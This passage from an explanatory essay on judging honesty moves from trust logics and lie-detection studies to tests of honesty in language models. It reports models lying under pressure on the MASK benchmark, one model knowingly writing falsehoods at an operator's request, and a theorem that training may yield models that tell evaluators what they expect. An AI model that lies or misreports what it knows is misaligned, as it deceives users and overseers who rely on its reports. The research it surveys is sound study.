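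Some consequences of their logic are harder to accept. If i trusts j about p and about "if p then q", she must trust him about q. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, p is "Company X is in excellent financial shape" and q is "it is worth investing in". Liau rejected this principle because you might trust someone's judgement on p and on "if p then q" but not on q. Leturc and Bonnet defend it by assuming that artificial agents reason perfectly. Their logic also implies that everyone trusts everyone about every logical truth, so a buyer who thinks all traders are liars must still trust each of them about "the kettle works or it doesn't".

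### A model of trusting a liar

Two worlds are enough to show that trust in a speaker's sincerity doesn't make him sincere. World 2 is the actual one.

| | World 1 | World 2 (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the kettle work? | Yes | No |
| Which world does the buyer consider possible? | World 1 | World 1 |
| Which world does the seller consider possible? | World 1 | World 2 |

In the actual world, the seller considers only world 2 possible, so he believes the kettle is broken. The buyer considers only world 1 possible, where the kettle works and the seller believes it does. So she believes that he believes it works.

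Leturc and Bonnet's models also include a trust relation, which leads from each world to one or more worlds. T p is true at a world if p is true at every world the relation leads to from there. Suppose the relation leads from both worlds only to world 1. The buyer then trusts the seller about the kettle in both worlds.

This model meets all their conditions:

- The trust relation leads somewhere from each world, so she never trusts him about both p and ¬p.
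- She trusts him about the same claims in both worlds, so she is right about her own trust.
- If you go from either world to the one the buyer considers possible, and from there to the one the seller considers possible, you reach world 1. The trust relation leads there too, which is what sincerity requires.
- Both people have consistent beliefs and are right about what they believe.

Leturc and Bonnet proved that everything derivable from their axioms is true in every model of this kind. In world 2, T p is true and Bⱼ p is false, so nobody can derive T p → Bⱼ p from the axioms. If the seller in that world tells the buyer that the kettle works, he is lying, but she still trusts his sincerity.

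Adding the credibility axiom doesn't help, because the model satisfies it too. She then also falsely believes that the kettle works. Any axiom that only requires a truster to have certain beliefs has the same limitation, since those beliefs may be false.

Trust can imply honesty if it is defined in terms of knowledge. Leturc and Bonnet quote Demolombe's 2004 definition, in which i trusts j's sincerity about p when i *knows* that if j tells her p, he believes p. Since nobody can know something false, j must believe p if he tells her p. Amgoud and Demolombe's later definition replaces "knows" with "believes", so i can be wrong about j's sincerity.

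Honesty enters Pearce and Uridia's logics less obviously, through KS. One of its axioms states that if something is true, a person believes that she doesn't disbelieve it. Suppose that q is false. Then she believes that she doesn't believe q, and if her beliefs are consistent, she can't also believe that she does. So whenever someone with consistent beliefs believes that she believes something, that thing is true.

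Now suppose that, in their logic with strong sincerity, she trusts the seller about the kettle. By the axiom they share with Liau, she believes that she trusts him. So she believes that she believes that he thinks the kettle works, and by the result about KS, he does think so. In this logic, then, nobody with consistent beliefs could trust a liar. The fault lies in KS, because people often believe something false and know that they believe it. Pearce and Uridia note that they could use the standard logic of belief instead, which would make the two-world model available again.

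*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) also introduces its logic with a real case in which a report could be trusted without being trustworthy. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell 0.95% within minutes, and some blamed trading programs that monitored the news. In the model, a trader who has read the tweet can't tell a world where the explosions happened from one where the report is false. If he trusts the tweet, he ignores the worlds where it isn't trustworthy, including the actual one, and so comes to believe that the economy is about to decline.

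### What the logics leave out

Leturc and Bonnet's axioms don't capture everything that makes trust different from an ordinary belief about someone's beliefs. You could define T p as Bᵢ Bⱼ p and satisfy all of them. Under that definition, a burglar who learned from the seller's diary that the seller believes the kettle works would trust the seller's sincerity, even if the two had never communicated. Leturc and Bonnet don't adopt this definition, and they allow people to withhold trust to protect themselves, but their axioms don't specify what else trust requires.

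These logics don't represent the buyer's reasons for trusting the seller either. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2024) includes reasons by defining trust in a claim as believing another claim and believing that it supports the first. A customer might trust that an Amazon vendor is good because she believes the vendor has excellent ratings and that vendors with such ratings are most likely good. Further information can remove the support. For example, a defective product suggests a bad vendor, but it may not if a refund follows.

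Trust is all or nothing in the logics of Liau, Pearce and Uridia, and Leturc and Bonnet, whereas the Beta model gives the buyer an estimate that can rise gradually. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, adds degrees to a logical model of expertise. He starts with a patient who believes that she is well and that her necklace contains a real diamond. Her doctor tells her that she has a throat infection and that the diamond is fake. She trusts him to tell sick people from healthy ones but not real diamonds from fakes, so she accepts what he says about the infection and ignores what he says about the diamond. To compare experts, Hunter then assigns a number to how much she trusts each one to tell two situations apart. These numbers measure trust in a speaker's knowledge, and Hunter leaves most questions about deceit aside.

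Change over time is harder to add. Jiang and colleagues can represent what someone believes before and after an announcement, but the set of sources she trusts stays fixed. If she learns something that rules out every world where those sources are trustworthy, she ends up believing everything, including contradictions. They note that she would then need to change whom she trusts, but do not say how. Hunter also sets aside how a person learns to trust someone.

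The buyer in the two-world model also loses nothing by trusting a liar, because the model doesn't include anything she wants. Herzig's *A minimal logic of trust* adds a goal. In it, i trusts j to do something when i has a goal and believes that j is able and willing to act and that the action would achieve the goal. This means that i depends on j and can be let down. But Herzig's language can't yet express goals about knowledge or belief, so it doesn't cover a buyer who just wants to know whether the kettle works.

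Herzig's logic also doesn't include a reaction to being let down. *Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*, by Bonnefon and Longin, comes closer to betrayal by combining logics of belief, choice, time and norms to link trust with anger. But anger is broader than betrayal, since the buyer could be just as angry with a stranger who knocked the kettle out of her hands.

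## Judging honesty from what people say and do

In a logical model, whoever builds the model decides what the seller believes. A buyer at a real stall has to find out. To judge whether he was honest with her, she needs to do three things:

1. Fix what he said, including what he meant her to take from it.
2. Find out what he believed when he said it.
3. Compare the two.

A listener may need some care to work out what a speaker is claiming. If he says a kettle works, he may mean that it boils water, or that it does so without tripping the fuse. Finding out what he believes is the hardest part. Once she knows both, she can usually compare them easily.

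She can't observe his belief, and if she asks whether he really thinks the kettle works, his answer is one more statement that he may not mean. His actions are ambiguous too, because what people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe. If he won't demonstrate the kettle, he may know that it is broken, or he may have no socket at the stall. Her best evidence will often be something he said or did without her in mind. Suppose he sent his brother a message that morning complaining that the element had gone. That would nearly settle the matter, since he had little reason to deceive his brother about it. (Researchers who elicit beliefs from AI models also look for settings with no known reason to misreport.)

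Usually she has no such message and can only check whether the kettle works. That tells her whether his statement was true, but it is evidence about his honesty only if honest sellers are less likely than dishonest ones to say something false.

### What one false statement shows

Suppose the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller is honest. Honest traders say something false 10% of the time, by mistake, and dishonest traders do so 50% of the time. The buyer takes the kettle home and it doesn't work.

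Imagine 100 traders like him. Eighty are honest, and 8 of them say something false. Twenty are dishonest, and 10 of them say something false. So 18 traders have made a false statement, and 8 of the 18 are honest. Bayes's rule gives the same answer:

P(honest | false statement) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

She should now think there is a 56% chance that he is dishonest and a 44% chance that he is an honest man who made a mistake. The chance that he lied about this kettle may be well below 56%, since dishonest traders make mistakes too.

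The answer depends heavily on how often honest traders are wrong:

| Honest traders say something false | Probability that he is honest after one false statement |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.07 |
| 10% of the time | 0.44 |
| 30% of the time | 0.71 |
| 50% of the time | 0.80 |

In the last row, she learns nothing about the trader's honesty from the broken kettle, because honest traders are wrong as often as dishonest ones. So she needs some idea of how much he knows about kettles before she can judge his honesty. If he had falsely told her that he had boiled water in it that morning, she could conclude much more, because he could hardly be mistaken about that.

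A second false statement would lower her estimate to 0.14 if his mistakes are independent of each other, but they may not be. An honest trader who tests everything with the same faulty meter and is wrong about one kettle will probably be wrong about the next, so the second false statement would be little further evidence of dishonesty. True statements raise her estimate, and three in a row after the first false one would return it to 0.82.

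Programmers who design trust models for software agents have often skipped this reasoning. When a customer experiences a different quality of service from the one an agent advertised, most of their models treat the gap as a sign of dishonesty and reduce trust. Gómez, Carbó and Earle (2007), in *Honesty and trust revisited*, object that this assumes all agents see the world in the same way. A seller may call a kettle quiet and a buyer find it loud because the seller is used to louder ones. Their own model uses the gap to improve predictions, whatever its cause. If a seller's ratings are always two stars above the buyer's, for example, the buyer can subtract two and keep using them. In their experiments, the model improved an agent's performance under some conditions in markets that kept changing. The correction is sensible as long as the gap stays steady, but it doesn't show whether the seller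 is dishonest or just easy to please.

### Reading a speaker's manner

If lying showed in people's faces, the buyer could tell what the seller believed by watching him. Many people think it does. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes a survey across 75 countries that asked people how they can tell when someone is lying. The most common answer, given by 64%, was that liars avoid eye contact.

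*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. Usually half the messages were lies, and the researchers knew which ones because most experiments of this kind instruct the speakers to lie. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speaker, had training or used equipment such as a polygraph.

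The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard. The best sample averaged 73%. Science News' *Lie defectives* covers a later analysis by the same researchers, in which the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than luck alone could have produced. Judges who felt sure were hardly more likely to be right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy.

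These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a hunch should change a person's belief. An average judge suspects 47% of lies, but also 39% of truths. If the buyer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the seller means what he says, and then suspects he is lying, she should lower that chance only to about 0.77.

Recent experiments also find that people are poor at detecting lies. For *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 people who each told one true and one invented story about a bad experience, such as an accident. The 246 participants judged eight stories each. They were right about 59% of the true stories and 38% of the invented ones, or 49% overall, and on a ten-point scale they rated the lies as credible as the truths. Watching a video, listening to a recording or reading a transcript made no difference.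 Participants who knew more about which verbal signs are valid gave true stories slightly higher ratings, but they were no better at catching lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers recognised 79% of truthful interviewees but only 47% of deceivers.

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few right ones to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), so they may be mistaking ignorance of a subject for dishonesty. But better knowledge of the signs wouldn't help much. Graham lists a slightly higher voice and wider pupils as the two best candidates for real signs, and compares them to the average height difference between men and women. Height alone can't tell you for certain which of two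 people is the man, and the signs of lying are weaker evidence than height.

One objection is that students who tell trivial lies on instruction have no reason to feel guilty or afraid, so they don't give themselves away as real liars do. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, designed an experiment to address this. Students played a trivia game for money with a partner who was secretly working for him. Partway through, the experimenter hurried off to take an emergency call, and the partner pointed out that the answers were in a folder in the room. An interviewer later asked the students whether they had cheated. Of the 126 students in the first version, 30 had cheated, and 18 of those denied it. These 18 had chosen to lie and had something to lose. The researchers also knew that these students believed they had cheated, since they would remember looking up the answers.

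Another 127 students watched recordings of the interviews. They correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. They believed 95% of the honest confessions, but also 88% of the false confessions that Levine had asked some innocent students to record. The judges probably relied on the fact that people rarely confess to something they haven't done, and the speakers' behaviour mattered little.

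Levine found that people judge a speaker by overall manner, believing someone who seems confident and friendly and doubting someone who seems tense or hesitant. This can mislead them, because plenty of honest people are tense and some liars are charming. Bond and DePaulo add that people with a strong motive to be believed tend to look deceptive whether or not they are lying. An honest seller who badly needs a sale may therefore look more deceptive than a dishonest seller who doesn't need it.

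A listener's general trust in people also affects her verdict. According to the research that *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews, trusting people believe more of what they hear but are neither better nor worse at telling lies from truths. Whether they are right more often depends on how common lies are. Nearly all the experiments in Bond and DePaulo's data used equal numbers of truths and lies, so *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the data with the frequency of lies in mind. If only one statement in ten were a lie, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, and a judge with the average scores above would be right 60% of the time.

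People mostly discover lies by means other than watching how the liar behaves. Graham describes a study by Hee-Sun Park and others, who asked 202 students how they had discovered the last lie somebody told them. The students discovered 32% of the lies through a third party, 18% through physical evidence, 14% through a confession and 31% through a mixture of methods. They discovered 2% from the liar's behaviour alone. Students couldn't report lies they had never discovered, so the study doesn't show how many lies people miss.

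In one of Graham's examples, a friend says she was at home sick, but somebody else saw her at the county fair all day. This is strong evidence of dishonesty because it shows both that her statement was false and that she must have known it was.

### Measuring lies without finding liars

Researchers can also estimate how much a group lies without knowing which members lied. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and the researchers pay an amount that depends on the number reported. Someone who reports the best-paying number may have been lucky. But the researchers know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate lying by comparing the whole group's reports with those frequencies.

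Suppose 1,000 people take part. About 167 of them should roll the worst-paying number. If only 65 report it, and nobody lies in order to earn less, those 65 rolled it and reported it honestly. Honest people roll that number one time in six, so the group must contain about 6 × 65 = 390 of them. Now suppose 350 people report the best-paying number, which is 183 more than expected. Someone who always claims the best number will have rolled a different one five times in six, so there are at most about 220 such people (five-sixths of 220 is 183). There may be fewer, because some of the extra reports may come from people who tell only smaller lies.

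These proportions match Fischbacher and Heusi's estimates from their own experiment in *Lies in Disguise. An experimental study on cheating*. They estimated that 39% of participants were honest and at most 22% lied as much as they could. Others lied but didn't claim the highest payment, perhaps because they wanted to keep seeming honest, even if only to themselves.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 to $6, honest reports would average $3.50 and always claiming the highest payment would yield $6, so this result corresponds to an average of about $4.10. Economists had long assumed that people would lie whenever it paid. The stakes in these games are small, but the paper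 cites several studies in which behaviour in the game correlated with cheating outside the laboratory.

The method works because it makes the speaker's belief easy to infer. A participant has just looked at the die, so a false report is almost certainly a lie. The buyer can't infer a kettle seller's belief so easily. She wants to know about one seller, and the die-roll results can at most help her choose a prior for people in general. Checking individual statements also wouldn't expose a participant who would have lied about a bad roll but happened to roll the best number, because that participant's report was truthful and sincere.

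### Sincerity rules for software

In the 1990s, computer scientists wanted programs from different companies to exchange messages in a common language. Two of the main candidates were KQML and FIPA-ACL. FIPA's standard had 22 kinds of message, and its rules for using them referred to the sender's state of mind. For example, a shop's program had to believe that a kettle was in stock before telling a customer's program that it was.

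Munindar Singh objected that no outsider could tell whether a program was following such a rule. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) summarises his criticism: a rule cannot serve as a standard if nobody can test for compliance with it. Companies usually keep their code private, and each may build its program differently. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) makes the same objection to such rules, because the internal representations of independent agents are hidden.

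Having the code wouldn't be enough either. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that nobody knew how to assign FIPA's kind of beliefs to a program. A variable set to 1 in the shop's program doesn't settle whether the program believes the kettle is in stock.

Wooldridge replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that has an exact meaning for any program. A program's state is the point it has reached in its code and the contents of its memory. In a given state, the program *knows* something if it is true at every moment in a run of the whole system when the program is in that state. If the variable is 1 only when there is a kettle on the shelf, then whenever the variable is 1, the program knows that there is a kettle. An inspector can try to prove from the code that the program never sends the message "in stock" without knowing this.

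The inspector needs a description of the whole system, including the other programs, and a customer rarely has one. Wooldridge's rule is also stricter than a test of sincerity because it doesn't allow for honest mistakes. Under this definition of knowledge, a program can't know something false. If a faulty sensor sets the variable to 1 when the shelf is empty, the program fails the test even though it reports exactly what its sensor recorded.

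Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), a joint paper by nine researchers including Singh, illustrates this with a sale. A merchant's offer commits the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. Anyone who can see the payment and the delivery can tell whether the merchant kept the commitment, without knowing what the merchant believes. The nine agreed that communication between independent agents should rest on social notions such as commitment. Two of them, Jones and Artikis, doubted that commitments alone were enough and stressed that any adequate account must allow for deceit.

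The idea has returned in work on AI agents built on language models. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), which compares two current agent protocols, reports that many modern approaches favor publicly observable commitments over beliefs and intentions. *The Civilization Framework* lists several recent systems that attach commitments to agents' messages, for instance as certificates.

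The seller at the flea market could commit to refunding the price if the kettle fails within a week. The buyer can then check whether he pays, and she may not care what he believed. But this tells her whether he keeps his commitments, not whether he was sincere. A seller who knew the element had burnt out might still pay the refund, having expected most buyers not to come back for it. An honest seller might fail to pay because somebody stole his cash box.

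### From a lie to a liar

Suppose the buyer does get to see the seller's message to his brother. She can now complete the check, because she knows that the seller told her the kettle worked when he believed it didn't. She has shown that he lied to her, and he will still have lied however honest he is from then on.

Bond and DePaulo observe that we assume honest people always act honestly, so calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. That is a serious accusation. In a 1968 study, students rated being a liar as the least desirable of 555 personality traits. But if honesty is a reliable disposition, as Christian Miller thinks, an honest person may occasionally act dishonestly and still be honest. In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments and found that dishonesty depended on the situation, including the size of the reward, and on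 personal factors such as age.

One lie can be strong evidence about a person. In the surveys Graham reviews, most people say they hardly ever lie, while a few say they lie many times a day. If those reports are roughly right, a small number of people tell a large share of all lies, and someone you catch in a lie is much more likely than average to be one of them. But most of the lies in these surveys were white lies, so the surveys are weaker evidence about a seller who lied for money.

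A run of honest statements can't prove that someone has an honest character. In the example with a prior of 0.8, twenty true statements in a row would raise the probability of honesty above 0.9999. But that calculation assumes that dishonest traders say something false half the time, whatever is at stake. Melanie doesn't fit this assumption, because she was scrupulously honest while she planned to steal all of someone's money.

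The buyer can allow for people like her by dividing the 0.2 probability of dishonesty into 0.15 for ordinary dishonest traders and 0.05 for patient ones, who talk exactly as honest traders do until there is something worth stealing. Twenty true statements all but rule out the ordinary kind, but they don't help the buyer tell a patient trader from an honest one, because both were equally likely to make them. The probability that he is honest therefore can't rise above 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94, however many true things he says about small matters.

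The buyer can learn more from occasions when a dishonest seller who was waiting for a profitable lie would have told one. If the seller volunteers that the kettle trips the fuse, and loses the sale as a result, he has probably passed up such a lie. This is evidence that he isn't just waiting for a chance to gain that much by lying, though he may still be waiting for a chance to gain more.

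## Testing honesty in language models

Each conversation with a language model starts from the text researchers supply, and nothing carries over to the next unless a product adds a memory. Researchers can therefore ask the same system the same question many times while changing only one circumstance. They can also ask for its opinion of a product in one conversation and have it sell the product in another, whereas a human seller asked privately about his kettle might remember the question when he sells it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that asking people what they believe can affect what they do next. They avoid this problem with models by asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations.

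Researchers can compare a model's statements with its beliefs, which a buyer can rarely do with a seller. But they only have access to elicited beliefs, which are what the model reports when it has no known reason to misreport.

### From elicited belief to pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of this kind with 1,500 examples written by people. They published 1,000 of the examples and kept back 500, so that they could tell if developers had tuned a model to the public ones. Each example concerns a factual question with a known answer, such as whether you can see living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page where one of the two organisations behind the benchmark publishes scores, describes the procedure for a yes-or-no question:

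1. Ask the model the question directly, three separate times. If its answers differ, it counts as having no belief.
2. Ask two related questions. If the answers don't fit the direct one, it again counts as having no belief.
3. Put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, and record its response.
4. Have a second language model work out which answer, if any, each response gives to the original question. A program then compares the answer under pressure with the elicited belief.

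If the two answers differ, the model has lied. For questions about numbers, the testers skip step 2. In about a quarter of the private examples, they skip both belief questions, because the instructions tell the model the facts and then encourage it to give the user a false account.

For the zoo question, to which the true answer is no, there are four possible results:

| Elicited belief | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
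|---|---|---|---|
| No mammoths | No mammoths | Yes | Yes |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | No | Yes |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | Yes | No |
| Mammoths | No mammoths | No | No |

In the last row the model says something true, so a test of truthfulness would give it credit for a lie.

Ren and colleagues tried to make sure that the pressure changed only what the model said. They left out prompts with supposed new evidence for the false answer, since those might change its belief. They also left out obvious fiction and silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese. They chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal, rather than check each answer for an intention to deceive.

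Of the 30 models tested, most lied in more than a third of the examples. The rates listed for ten of them ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that measured only correct answers would not have shown this difference in honesty.

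These rates don't show how often models lie in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, contributors wrote the prompts to work against a particular set of 2024 models, so the prompts are harder than a typical conversation.

Many newer models do much better. The score is the share of examples in which the model didn't lie, and the highest on the private examples is 96%, compared with 60% for a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But newer models don't always score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower MASK score for that model than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

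### What counts as a lie

A model that refused every request would score 100% on MASK, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Answers to questions where the model has no stable belief don't count as lies either. Scale Labs puts these two kinds of answer at roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. In the original results, no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of examples, although the best of them avoided lying in over 70%.

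In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators defends this choice by arguing that a model that always evades the question has told no lies of commission. In the same comment, the creator concedes that MASK also counts lies of omission as evasion, though they still manipulate what the user believes. Mary, who answered a question about her ex-boyfriend by mentioning his illness, would probably pass the benchmark.

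The second language model, which interprets the responses, also makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated procedure on 86% of them. With that much disagreement, a two-point gap between models near the top of the table doesn't mean much.

A harder problem is deciding whom the model is lying to. Anthropic traces the drop in Mythos 5.1's score to cases where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steers the model towards a falsehood. The model then writes, for example, that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It recognises in its written reasoning that the claim is false, but makes it anyway because of the instructions and because it judges that the request would do little harm.

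The operator who wrote those instructions isn't deceived, but someone who later reads the text might be. This resembles the case of Howard and Laskowski's accountant, who keeps a promise to the boss by lying to the auditors. According to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories openly ask for the false claim, as do about half in the disinformation category. A low score may therefore mean that a model will write falsehoods on request, so a user who only wants to know whether it will deceive *her* needs other evidence.

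Although Mythos 5.1 became less honest in one kind of situation, it became more honest in another. In Anthropic's automated audit, which ran the model through about 4,100 simulated investigations, it was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed tasks or to misrepresent the contents of files and messages.

MASK also can't detect a falsehood that a model repeats in every setting. The test treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its sincere belief, and compares that with its answer under pressure. If training has led the model to deny a fact in both cases, the two answers will match and the model will pass.

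### Whether reasoning helps

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. You might expect this to make them more honest, since it gives them a chance to notice that a request involves a lie. The scores that Scale Labs publishes for early 2025 models show no such general rule:

| Model | MASK score with no reasoning, or the least | MASK score with reasoning, or the most |
|---|---|---|
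| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1 | 49.5 |
| o3-mini | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The ten-point gain for Claude is well outside the margins of error, but the other two differences are within them. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 57.3 and its ordinary model V3 scored 44.5, but the two models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

How a model uses its reasoning presumably depends on its training. A model that notices a falsehood may decline to state it or, like Mythos 5.1, find a reason to carry on. A MASK score is an average over the situations that the testers chose, so it doesn't show when a model is dishonest, which people relying on the model would also want to know.

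### When actions reveal more than reports

Yamin and colleagues test a model's reports against its decisions. Suppose a model reads patients' records and reports each patient's probability of heart disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same records and decides whether to diagnose the disease. If the reported probability is what the model believes, its decisions should contain no information about who is ill beyond what that probability already provides.

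In a hypothetical group of 100 patients for whom the model reported a 30% probability of disease, 30 have the disease and the model diagnoses it in 40.

| Model's decision | Patients | Ill, if the report captures all it knows | Ill, if it acts on more than it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose heart disease | 40 | 12 (30%) | 24 (60%) |
| Rule it out | 60 | 18 (30%) | 6 (10%) |

In the third column, the model made different decisions about patients it rated equally likely to be ill, but the differences were random. In the fourth, it picked out the sick patients far better than someone could using only the 30% figure, so it must have used information that its report left out.

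Statisticians call the condition *conditional independence* and write it as

a ⊥ θ | p

where a is the action, θ is whether the patient is ill and p is the reported probability. Given p, learning a tells you nothing more about θ. The report doesn't have to be accurate. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would be badly wrong about the risk, but it would still pass as long as half of each group were ill. Like MASK, the test separates honesty from accuracy.

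The testers also don't need to know what the model wants. One model might dread missing a case and another might dread a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition holds for any agent that chooses its probabilities of acting, qₐ, to maximise

Σₐ qₐ · (expected value of a) − C(q)

Here C is a penalty that leads the agent to choose somewhat randomly instead of always taking the best action. The patient's record affects the expected values only through the agent's belief about the disease, so if you fix that belief, the record cannot affect the choice.

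This requires assuming that the agent cares about the action and the disease but not directly about other things in the record. Without this restriction, a tester could attribute any behaviour to the agent's preferences. For example, a model might decline to diagnose elderly patients out of caution, while its sincere estimates give too little weight to age. Its refusals would help to predict who is ill, so it would fail the test. Yamin and colleagues count this caution as part of the model's belief, because no observation of its choices could distinguish caution from belief.

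The test covered four medical tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used a paediatric expert's statistical models of why infants have a fever or cry. In each case the language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models tested were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

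All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, though for two of those three the margin of error included zero. The reduction also varied by task, averaging 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. For the stronger models, then, the reported probability left out little of the information in their decisions.

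A model may fail the test without lying, because it may be unable to put everything that drives its decisions into a percentage. Similarly, an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to justify a higher number, and she isn't dishonest when she reports the lower one.

Passing doesn't prove honesty either. A model that reported random numbers and diagnosed at random would satisfy the condition, because its actions would carry no information about anybody. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check whether a model's choices move in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises. The choices clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever.

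A model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass both checks. For example, it could halve every probability, reporting 40% when it believes 80% and 30% when it believes 60%. It would still hold the same real belief about every patient with a report of 40%, so its actions would add no information beyond the report. Its choices would also still change in the right direction as its reports rose. Comparing its reports with the patients' outcomes would show that they were too low, but an honest model that underestimated risk would look the same. Yamin and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent, and that passing them is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it.

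### Training a model to satisfy its evaluator

People most want honest answers from a capable system about things they can't check themselves. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers could train a system to give such answers. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own picture of the world.

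Friedl and colleagues give an example in which developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. The model could learn to say whether it thinks the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. They call the second kind of model an *evaluation simulator*. As long as the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, both models give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model then reports the fault, while the simulator says the code is fine.

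Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. Training rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator never makes a mistake in the situations used for training.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training situations, so it may produce any of them.

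Under these conditions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would give. By condition 2, the same behaviour is best for both goals throughout training. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore performs optimally in training, and by condition 4 the strategy may produce such an agent. By condition 3, the evaluator is wrong in at least one situation, and the agent gives the same wrong answer in that situation.

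The theorem shows only what may happen, without giving a probability, and it depends heavily on condition 4. Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Perhaps honest agents are simpler, and training tends to find simple solutions. If developers could establish that, their strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. But they couldn't establish it by looking at the answers in training, because both agents give the same ones.

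The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. For example, if the engineer always approves code with a certain kind of fault, the agent is rewarded for calling that code correct but not for calling it faulty. According to a second theorem, every agent that performs optimally in such training is an evaluation simulator, and so dishonest. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

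The same reasoning limits what a test of behaviour can show. If the testers know all the right answers, an evaluation simulator will give those answers. It could also do well on MASK, whose questions have known answers, by sticking to those answers under pressure. The test that Yamin and colleagues devised might catch it in some cases, because outcomes can become known after the model has answered. The test would detect a simulator that reported the risk a human doctor would estimate but made diagnoses using its own better judgement, but not one that also made the diagnoses the doctor would make.

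### Looking inside the model

The theorem covers training that depends only on what an agent does. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator may behave alike but work differently inside, so researchers who could read a model's internal states might be able to tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues leave this possibility open and suggest using information about internal states to give feedback during training.

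Researchers would still have to work out which internal state is the belief. One common method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. In these examples, the true statements are also the ones a person would call true, so the probe may learn to detect either property. Researchers would then face the engineer's problem again with the probe.

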